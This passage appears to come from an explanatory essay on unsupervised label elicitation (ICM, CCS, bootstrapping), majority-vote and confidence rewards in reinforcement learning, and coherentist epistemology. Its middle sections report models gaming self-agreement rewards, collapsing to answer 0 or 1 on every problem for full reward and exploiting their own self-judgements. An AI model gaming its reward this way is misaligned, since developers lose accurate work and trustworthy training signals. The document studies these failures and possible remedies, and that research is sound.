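3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Two labellings treat honesty and correct code alike without breaking any logical rule. One marks statements 2 and 4 as true, and the other marks 1 and 3. Nothing in CCS would favor either one. ICM gives the first a higher score because a pretrained model has learned how people use the word "harmless" and assigns those labels a higher probability. The model's training breaks the tie, as priority for observations did in Thagard and Verbeurgt's theory.

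A dataset of 1,000 statements has 2^1000 possible labellings, so ICM can't check them all. It searches step by step instead:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and resolves any conflicts between them.
2. It picks another example, preferably one that a logical rule connects to those it has labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most likely. It can also pick an example again to correct an earlier mistake.
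3. If the new label conflicts with an old one, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and chooses the one with the highest U.
4. If U has risen, it keeps the change. If U has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T).

T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At first, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 points about 61% of the time. By the thousandth step, this rate falls to about 2%. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. In one test, Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, and its final accuracy fell only moderately.

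### One label for everything

Mutual predictability has its own degenerate solution. If every example is labeled "True", the model can easily predict the same label for the next one. Wen and colleagues added the logical rules to prevent this.

For maths problems, the rule is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. Suppose one question is how many eggs fit in four rows of six, with the proposed answers 24 and 10, and another is the price of five $3 tickets, with the proposed answers $15 and $8. Suppose also that the model predicts each label with 95% confidence when all four labels are the same, and with 90% confidence when all four are correct. The formula counts each conflicting pair twice, once in each order.

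| Labels for 24, 10, $15 and $8 | Mutual predictability | Inconsistencies | U if α = 1 | U if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |
| True, false, true, false | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| False, false, false, false | −0.21 | 0 | −0.21 | −10.3 |

When α is 1, the penalty for inconsistency makes the correct labels score well above labelling everything "true". When α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with, the penalty is too small to have this effect. The probabilities in the table are invented, but Wen and colleagues did find that maximizing U alone left many inconsistent labels, so their search also repairs conflicts directly. If 24 and 10 are both labelled true, the search considers only combinations in which at least one is labelled false.

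The rule doesn't exclude the last row, because two different answers can both be false. Only the model's knowledge of arithmetic counts against this labelling, by making "false" an unlikely label for 24. A stricter rule prevents this when the task is to compare two responses. ICM requires one of the statements "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" to be labelled true and the other false.

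How much the rules matter depends on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed them, the search almost always collapsed to a single label on a dataset of such comparisons, but rarely on a dataset of common misconceptions.

### How accurate were the labels?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three standard datasets. GSM8K contains proposed solutions to school maths problems, TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that people often get wrong, and Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot responses to compare for helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran the search without any correct labels, trained Llama models on the labels it produced, and measured the models' accuracy on new examples.

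The table compares this with training on each dataset's own labels and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model. It also gives the accuracy of CCS probes, for which Wen and colleagues chose the best layer and direction. Alpaca's labels are single human judgements, so they are less reliable than those for GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

| Task | Dataset's own labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
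|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | Not tested |

The last row comes from a task that models do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to decide which the man wrote. With ICM's labels it was right about 80% of the time. Five human annotators were right an estimated 60% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. Wen and colleagues found the annotators' labels perfectly consistent, so consistency was clearly not enough to make them accurate.

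Wen and colleagues also changed some of ICM's labels at random while keeping the overall accuracy the same. Models did substantially worse with the altered labels, so the benefit of ICM's labels didn't come only from their accuracy.

A larger experiment used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model, which scores responses, on the labelled pairs. Its scores were then used to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, with the ICM version ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and coding. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, judged this comparison, so it doesn't show which assistant people would prefer. The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's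 labels.

Wen and colleagues designed one more task to make the method fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The correct label always favoured that poem, but they asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The rule "poems that mention the sun are better" is fully consistent, but nothing in the model's training would lead the search to it.

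### What made the method work?

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with simpler methods and measured how much each one closed the gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and a model with correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, which suggests that examples work partly by showing the model what kind of task it faces.

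Their best simple method is a form of bootstrapping. The model labels some statements unaided, and the researchers add those labels to its prompt as examples for labeling more. After each round, they resolve any conflicts in favour of the answer the model is most confident about. This method closed 83% to 100% of the gap without explicitly maximizing mutual predictability, although it may increase mutual predictability indirectly.

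They also found a serious flaw in the TruthfulQA test. The consistency rule depended on the correct answers, because it required answers to the same question to share a label if the dataset gave them the same one. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires all four to be true or all four to be false. They can't all be true, so the model can infer that they are all false without knowing anything about the cities. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA therefore depended on outside information.

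Shrivastava and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the other results. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Wen and colleagues had confirmed that these were the settings used for the published results. Without correct labels to check against, a user would not know when to stop the search. The search is also slow because each step recalculates how well the model predicts every label so far, while the computation needed for bootstrapping grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

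Shrivastava and colleagues also increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Training on correct labels then improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, but their simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to nearly chance. They didn't test ICM at this size. They suggest that large training sets teach a model something new, while a model's own labels can only bring out what it already knows.

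### When truth is not what stands out

These datasets suit a search for coherent labels because truth is the most obvious difference between the examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when each of these conditions fails.

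They replaced ICM's full search with bootstrapped prompting because it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. ICM itself might do somewhat better or worse, but it relies on the same knowledge in the pretrained model. They also tested CCS, principal component analysis and a probe trained on correct labels for an easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another. All the methods used Llama 3.1 models.

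In the first test, each maths problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it stands out more to the model.

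They also used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the comment's toxicity about as well as, or better than, its explicitness.

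**Unbalanced data.** A developer who wants a model to detect malicious commands will have mostly harmless examples. This test scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random harmless sequence of computer commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller.

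Unbalanced data didn't always hurt performance. On the maths problems, CCS and principal component analysis worked as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers. Both methods worked much worse when every solution was right.

**Questions without answers.** Canavan and colleagues then mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score the maths solutions as clearly right or wrong and give the political opinions middling scores. They measured the share of the total variation in a method's scores that came from variation among the maths solutions. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike, and approaches 100% if all the political opinions get a middling score. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%.

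In a later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues report that a few of the methods had learned only to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting marked every politically liberal answer as correct. This labelling is coherent, and a model can easily predict each label from the others, but it treats opinions as facts.

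A reader who replicated ICM described a similar outcome in a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement. The search divided a set of everyday moral dilemmas between restraint and self-care on one side and assertive, duty-bound action on the other. This is a sensible way to sort the dilemmas, but it doesn't make either side right.

### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways to make the methods more reliable. First, they trained a probe with the CCS loss and correct labels for the easier task at the same time, hoping that the labels would rule out irrelevant patterns. Second, they combined up to 256 probes in case some of them had found the truth. They weighted these either by whether they agreed with the rest or by how well they did on the easier task.

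Combining probes based on principal components was the only approach that tracked accuracy rather than political leaning on the political statements. But it didn't work on the online comments, and no method did well on all three kinds of test.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito et al., 2024) had earlier proposed a different remedy: sort the pairs of activations into clusters and subtract each cluster's average from the activations in it, so that a distracting feature no longer dominates. Canavan and colleagues found that this made no appreciable difference when the distracting feature was the professor's opinion.

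The researchers could detect all these failures because they had the correct labels, which nobody has in the situations unsupervised methods are meant for. In those situations, a method that had learned to predict a professor's opinion would still produce confident, consistent labels, and nobody could detect the error from its coherence score.

### Coherent labels for group values

Some later work uses ICM to find out what people value. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies it to moral judgements. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses it to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as Jordanians or American Democrats. For these predictions, a label is correct if it matches what the group tends to say, so the search doesn't have to decide which group is right.

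Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to label survey questions as a member of a given group would, then put those examples into a model's prompt and tested the model on new questions. On opinions by country, the model was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with labels from real survey answers. On American political opinions, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When they changed some of ICM's labels at random but kept the labels' overall accuracy the same, the model's performance fell by about eight points on both surveys. On the country questions, it then did no better than it had without examples.

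The method didn't help every group. Predictions for Turkey and Jordan improved a lot, but those for Nigeria and Russia showed no significant gain and those for Brazil got worse. Predictions also improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for political independents. One of the smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that pretrained models were trained on too little text from some populations to predict their views.

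Their remedy is to ask people about the questions on which ICM is least sure of a group's answer. They found that these human labels improved predictions more than the same number of labels for arbitrary questions. But this approach depends on the model being unsure where it is likely to be wrong. It would be much less useful in a case like Canavan and colleagues' test, where the methods were as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic.

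## What happens when language models are rewarded for agreeing with themselves?

Researchers have also used agreement as a training reward. Unlike a search for coherent labels, which leaves the language model unchanged, this training changes the model in whatever way makes its answers agree more often. This removes one of the external constraints that the search relied on. The training often makes models better at mathematics at first, but if it continues long enough, many of them end up giving the same answer to every problem.

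### The training loop

Developers often train models on maths problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares their final answers with the known correct one, and an update makes the successful solutions more likely. With a majority-vote reward, the model's own most common answer takes the place of the correct one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, divide each round into four steps:

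1. The model writes several solutions to each problem in a small batch.
2. For each problem, the program treats the most common final answer as correct.
3. Every solution with that answer earns 1, and every other solution earns 0.
4. One update makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the next round begins.

The next round's votes come from the updated model, so the model helps to set its own targets.

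Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the model answers 10 cents in 60% of its solutions and 5 cents in the other 40%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where an update would lead if training carried it through completely. If the leading answer has probability p, its new probability is

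p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. In other words, each complete update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the odds of "10 cents" start at 1.5 and double each time.

| Complete updates | Odds of "10 cents" | Probability of "10 cents" | Probability of "5 cents" |
|---|---|---|---|
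| 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 48 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 1,536 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The calculation would be the same if 10 cents were correct. Each round of real training moves the model only part of the way, but He et al. prove that the leading answer's probability still approaches 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more likely.

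When only a few solutions vote, the leading answer sometimes loses. In a vote among three, 5 cents would win about 35% of the time. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates that with three votes the average push on an answer with probability p is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is positive above 50% and negative below it, so occasional wins for 5 cents slow the drift toward the leading answer but don't reverse it.

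This calculation can account for early gains. Suppose a model answers 100 problems, each with two possible answers. It gives its leading answer 60% of the time on every problem, and that answer is correct on 70 of them. A single solution is then right 54% of the time on average. As the probability of each leading answer approaches 100%, accuracy rises to 70%. Someone who asks the model once is now more likely to get a correct answer, but a majority vote among many solutions from the untrained model would have been just as accurate.

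He et al. found similar results when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems one at a time with a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Rewarding confidence instead of votes

Some methods reward the model's confidence in its output instead of using a vote. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads this probability, so an entropy reward is higher when the model concentrates it on a few tokens. A self-certainty reward measures how far the probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance. Both rewards are averages over all the tokens in the solution. Another reward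 is the probability of the entire solution, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

All these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, but the model can exploit them in different ways. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so rewarding it favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a solution of ten tokens has a probability of about 35% and one of a hundred tokens about 0.003%. In tests by He and colleagues, the model's solutions became too brief. Under entropy rewards the model repeated itself, since predictable filler lowers the average entropy per token. For example, if 20 tokens have an average entropy of 1, adding 80 tokens with no entropy lowers the average to 0.2.

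Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly in those tests. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

### How training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by rewarding it for matching the majority answer among 32 of its own solutions. When it trained on two sets of competition problems, its best scores on separate tests matched those from training with correct answers. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved for 400 to 600 updates and reached about 75% of the final performance achieved with correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, it responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

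A model that answers 1 to every problem gets a perfect majority-vote reward, because all its answers agree with the majority. This is the same kind of degenerate solution as labelling every statement "true", but here training has damaged the model itself.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) warned that a model could earn the reward by answering 0 to every maths problem. Rahman and colleagues later observed this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science problems. The model improved temporarily, then collapsed after about 500 updates. They published two of its solutions from update 846. In one, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both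 solutions earned the full reward.

These two solutions suggest that a collapsed model may still be able to solve a problem. The vote compares only final answers, so the reward doesn't require the final answer to follow from the reasoning before it. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote nonsense before its constant answer, so a collapsed model's reasoning isn't always sound.

The result also depends on the starting model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra training in mathematics improved under majority voting without collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths as its reward rose.

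He et al. found that the number of training problems also matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model's reward kept rising while its real accuracy fell. When they repeated the smaller runs from three random starting points, the model never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512. Adjusting the training settings only changed when the model collapsed, and it still did so after about 1,000 updates with the most stable combination they found.

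### Why one answer spreads to every problem

In the bat-and-ball calculation, the model converges on the most common initial answer to each problem separately, so it might settle on 10 cents for the ball and 24 for the number of eggs in four rows of six. Its accuracy would never fall below that of the original vote. The calculation therefore doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. For that to happen, training on one problem must affect the model's answers to others.

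Ding argues that they do so through shared parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. In a simplified version, each of N problems has two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds that the model answers A to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects every problem, and λ sets the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v might stand for a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Each uᵢ receives 1/N of the training signal, but v receives signal from every problem.

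Suppose the model answers A with a probability of 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. By Ding's formula, the first half push v toward A with a strength of 0.048, and the second half push it equally hard toward B. The pushes cancel until chance in the sampling moves v slightly, say toward A. If the probabilities of A become 65% and 45%, the push toward A grows to 0.068 and the push toward B shrinks to 0.025. The net push moves v further toward A, and eventually the probability of A passes 50% on the second half of the problems, making A the majority answer there too.

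This doesn't happen when the model is confident. If the probabilities of A start at 90% and 10%, a similar nudge takes them to about 92% and 12.5%. The push toward A is then 0.062 and the push toward B is 0.082, so v moves back. With votes among three solutions, the behavior changes when the leading answers have a probability of about 79%.

The outcome is therefore a race. Training makes the model more confident on each problem, which protects it, but this takes longer when there are more problems to share the signal. The shared bias grows at a speed that doesn't depend on N. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, roughly

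N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F\*/F))

where δ is the size of the initial nudge, F is the push at the model's starting confidence, and F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. In Ding's simulations with λ at 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than guessing, while the reward rose almost to 1. The threshold is close to the one in He and colleagues' experiments, but this is weak evidence because Ding chose the value of λ and didn't measure it in a language model.

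A test on a small neural network gives better support. The network read six digits and had to judge whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It collapsed more often when it trained on more problems or started out less confident. Ding then built a version whose answer had to reverse whenever the two halves of the input swapped places, so no parameter could push every problem toward the same answer. That version collapsed only when Ding added a shared bias back in.

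The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions based on the untrained network were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory rated as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test pretrained language models, so shared parameters are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for their collapse.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

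Shared parameters can also make majority voting work better than the bat-and-ball calculation allows. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on majority votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on a standard test. If training had only strengthened the answers already leading, the accuracy of the vote would have stayed the same.

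Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole update rather than at single problems. Each update moves the model's parameters by the sum of small contributions from every problem in the batch. A hundred equal contributions add up to a hundred times the length of one if they point in the same direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated. Learning to reason more carefully helps with many problems, so the contributions from correct votes partly share a direction. Those from a wrong vote for 10 cents on one problem and a wrong vote for 17 on another have little in common and mostly cancel.

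To test this, they took solutions from five Qwen and Llama models and calculated the update that majority votes would produce and the one that correct answers would produce. They compared the directions of the two updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for noise from the limited number of problems, the cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 for all five models.

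A wrong vote also had little influence on its own problem, because training on a problem accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the full update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. So a model could learn from training on other problems that the ball costs 5 cents, even though the vote on this one rewards 10 cents.

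Next, Wilson and colleagues took correct rewards and reversed some of them. They chose the solutions either at random or by a common rule, which was to reverse the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards reversed | Cosine when chosen at random | Cosine when chosen by a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
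| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are a side effect of the noise correction. Random errors did not change the direction of the update even when almost a third of the rewards were wrong, but the same number of errors that all leaned the same way turned it away from the correct direction.

He and colleagues found a case in which errors did little harm. They trained the model only on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. It became certain of the wrong answers, yet its scores on two separate maths competitions improved. However, Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the early gains from majority voting may not have come from the voting.

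Votes can stand in for correct answers only if the model's mistakes are specific to individual problems and each batch contains enough varied problems for the mistakes to cancel. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per update. They expect votes to fail where the same misconception affects many problems, or where training returns to the same problems until errors accumulate. Even when the conditions held, correct answers worked better over a whole run. After 20 updates, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct answers.

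These results are compatible with Ding's account. A bias toward answering 0 pushes the answers to every problem in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. The experiments also cover different stages of training. The 20 updates in Wilson and colleagues' run used 5,120 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. A run as short as Wilson and colleagues' may end before a shared bias has had time to grow.

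### Can collapse be prevented?

The most direct remedy is to take the votes once, before training, and keep them. A model that answers 1 to everything then earns a reward only on problems whose stored answer is 1. When Shafayat and colleagues did this, training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with fresh votes.

But the stored mistakes never get corrected. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the update that correct answers would give. This doesn't contradict the finding by Shafayat and colleagues, who measured test scores rather than updates and used different models. Fixed targets probably prevent the constant answer but somewhat limit what the model can learn.

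*Co-rewarding* (2025) adds a rephrased version of each question and uses votes on both versions. On three Qwen models, ordinary majority votes became much less accurate during training, while the accuracy of the paired votes stayed stable. However, a model that answers 0 to both versions still gets a perfect score, though the second vote makes that solution harder to reach, perhaps because a bias has to win under both wordings.

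Zhang and colleagues reward solutions whose intermediate steps support their own final answer. After each step, they measure the probability the model assigns to each of the answers in its samples. A solution scores well if its own answer is the most likely one after most steps, and if no other answer is the most likely after a late step. This should lower the score of a solution that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct solved 51.2% of the problems on a maths test after training with this reward, compared with 51.8% after training on correct answers.

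The method needs at least two different answers to compare. If every sample ends in 0, 0 is the most likely candidate after every step, whatever the reasoning contains. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for exploring less predictable text, which should help keep the answers varied.

**Variety across problems.** A designer could also reward the model for giving different answers to different problems. Ding tried this on the small network by adding a bonus for an even balance between the two answers. The network stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to the level of guessing. It divided the problems evenly by some pattern unrelated to the task. Many wrong ways of answering have an even balance, so the bonus didn't rule them out.

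Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the one-third of DAPO problems where the original model's solutions agreed most often. Choosing problems this way requires no correct answers. Training didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and the model did about as well as one trained on correct answers to the full set. This result fits Ding's theory, in which confident models resist a shared bias, but the selection may only postpone the collapse. Early in training, the model's solutions already agreed about 90% of the time, so it could gain little more reward by cheating.

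Training on a small set of problems seems to be stable because once all the model's solutions to a problem agree, the reward no longer favours one over another and the model stops changing. This limits both the harm training can do and how much the model can learn. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of a maths competition, it improved on those problems and on a different competition.

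Rahman and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B further before the voting began, first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions that showed their reasoning. The model then improved under majority voting. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed didn't have this effect. The extra training is a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged but makes the model's leading answers more likely to be right and to be supported by its reasoning.

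Developers who expect collapse can stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Performance on several other tests peaked at nearly the same point as performance on these problems, so the small sample was enough. This method relies on correct answers that the model can't influence. Developers wouldn't have such answers for problems that no person can solve, though they might use easier problems from the same subject.

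Checking whether correct answers still appear among the model's solutions also requires knowing those answers. In the bat-and-ball example, the correct answer falls to 2% of solutions after five complete updates. More than half of all sets of 32 solutions would then omit it, and voting within those sets could not recover it. He and colleagues propose a related measure, the point in training at which the model's rewards almost never match those that correct answers would give. Across seven models, those that reached this point later tended to gain more from ordinary training. He and colleagues say the measure needs no correct answers, but their definition compares the model's rewards with rewards based on those answers.

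Developers can detect some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell just as the reward jumped and the model diverged sharply from its original version. Developers could also count how many unrelated problems receive the same final answer. This would expose a model that answers 0 to everything, but not one like Ding's network, whose answers were balanced but still wrong.

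He and colleagues also tried a reward based on checking instead of voting. The task was to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, which is hard to do but easy to verify. The model wrote a solution, and its own judgement of whether the solution was correct served as the reward. At around 200 updates, its judgements became less accurate as it began to exploit them, but they recovered and its real performance kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried. The rules of arithmetic fix what counts as a correct solution, but the reward still depends on the model applying them correctly.

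## When does more coherence mean more truth?

Training a model to agree with itself raised its accuracy in some experiments, but in others the model ended up giving the same wrong answer to every problem. Philosophers have debated for decades when coherence is a sign of truth, and have worked out fairly exact conditions. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues published a theory of language models that addresses the same question for a model's answers.

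### Two objections to coherentism

Suppose a painting disappears from a museum. In one account, the night guard had debts, copied a key and stole the painting. In another, the director hid it to collect the insurance and forged an inspection report. Someone could add detail to either account until it was coherent. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be others that are just as coherent and contradict it. If coherence were enough to justify beliefs, anyone who believed either account would be justified, though at most one of the two is true.

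The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a set of beliefs can be coherent without any contact with the world. Both accounts could be perfectly coherent even if the painting had only been sent for cleaning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most influential coherentists answer both objections by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as BonJour's "cognitively spontaneous" ones. A theory about the painting then has to fit what the staff saw, which rules out many invented stories. C. I. Lewis and BonJour disagreed about what makes such reports credible. Lewis thought each report must have some credibility of its own before coherence can add to it, while BonJour thought agreement among independent reports could make them credible even if each was worthless alone.

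On Lewis's view, coherence can only strengthen support that already exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers don't usually call a theory coherentist if it gives coherence only this role.

### What agreeing witnesses add

Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because false witnesses had so many other stories to choose from. A simple model makes this precise. Let h be the probability of a claim before anyone reports it. Each witness reports the claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false, and x is the ratio q/p. The witnesses are independent, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report tells us nothing more about what the others will report. After n matching reports, the probability of the claim is

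h / (h + (1 − h) × xⁿ)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flood has washed away a footbridge, and several hikers report that it has. In the second column of the table, each hiker is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false, so x is 0.25. In the third column, only the first hiker went to look, and the others repeat what he told them. In the last column, the hikers toss a coin to decide what to report.

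| Matching reports | Independent and partly reliable | Copies of the first report | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 10% |
| 4 | 97% | 31% | 10% |

The last column shows why BonJour's claim is wrong. If a single report doesn't change the probability that what it says is true, the witness must be equally likely to make the report whether it is true or false. Then x is 1, so xⁿ is also 1 however many witnesses agree. Michael Huemer gave a similar argument in 1997, and Olsson proved a more general version in 2002. By then BonJour had begun to move away from coherentism, in work published in 1989 and 1999.

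He still has defenders. Roche takes him to mean by "no credibility" only that a single report leaves the claim at a probability of 50%. This is an odd definition, because a hiker whose report raises the chance that a bridge is missing from 10% to 50% is a useful witness. Huemer later rejected his own argument and proposed different definitions of independence and of worthless testimony. Under these definitions, agreement can raise the probability of a claim, though he hasn't shown that it must. Ted Poston argues that the problem comes from the probabilistic framework and doesn't affect Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why a high score on Thagard's measure should indicate truth.

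Independence is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), imagine a murder inquiry in which one source says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but this is weak evidence that it is true if the sources have talked to one another, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. To be independent, each source must have observed the fact it reports.

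By this standard, a language model's repeated answers to a question are weak evidence of the truth. If a model tends to answer that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, sampling it 32 times is much like interviewing one confused witness 32 times. The samples reliably show what the model tends to answer, but they share any misconception it has.

### Can a more coherent set be less likely to be true?

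In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent does not make it more likely to be true. Adding a belief that explains the others can make the set more coherent, but the new belief could also be false, so the chance that all the beliefs are true usually falls.

The claims about Tweety illustrate this if we change the numbers a little. Suppose Tweety is picked at random from a zoo with 1,000 animals. Of its 300 birds, 20 can't fly, and 15 of those are penguins. Of the other 700 animals, 680 can't fly. Tweety has a 2% chance of being a bird that can't fly and a 1.5% chance of being a penguin. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" to "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" therefore makes it less likely that all the claims are true, although Shogenji's ratio rises from about 0.1 to 4.8.

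These are the probabilities before anyone has reported anything. Charles Cross replied in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999) that the argument does not count against BonJour's theory, because the relevant probability is that the beliefs are true given that somebody holds them. Luc Bovens and Olsson made a similar point about reports in 2002, with an example in which the larger set was more probable once all the reports had been made.

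The witness model shows how this can happen. If independent sources report several different claims, the probability that all of them are true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

where a₀ is the prior probability that every claim is true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. The table applies this to Tweety.

| | Bird, cannot fly | Bird, cannot fly, penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji's ratio | 0.1 | 4.8 |
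| Chance that all are true, before any reports | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| After reports from sources 10 times as likely to report a truth | 17% | 60% |
| After reports from sources 1.25 times as likely to report a truth | 2.5% | 2.3% |

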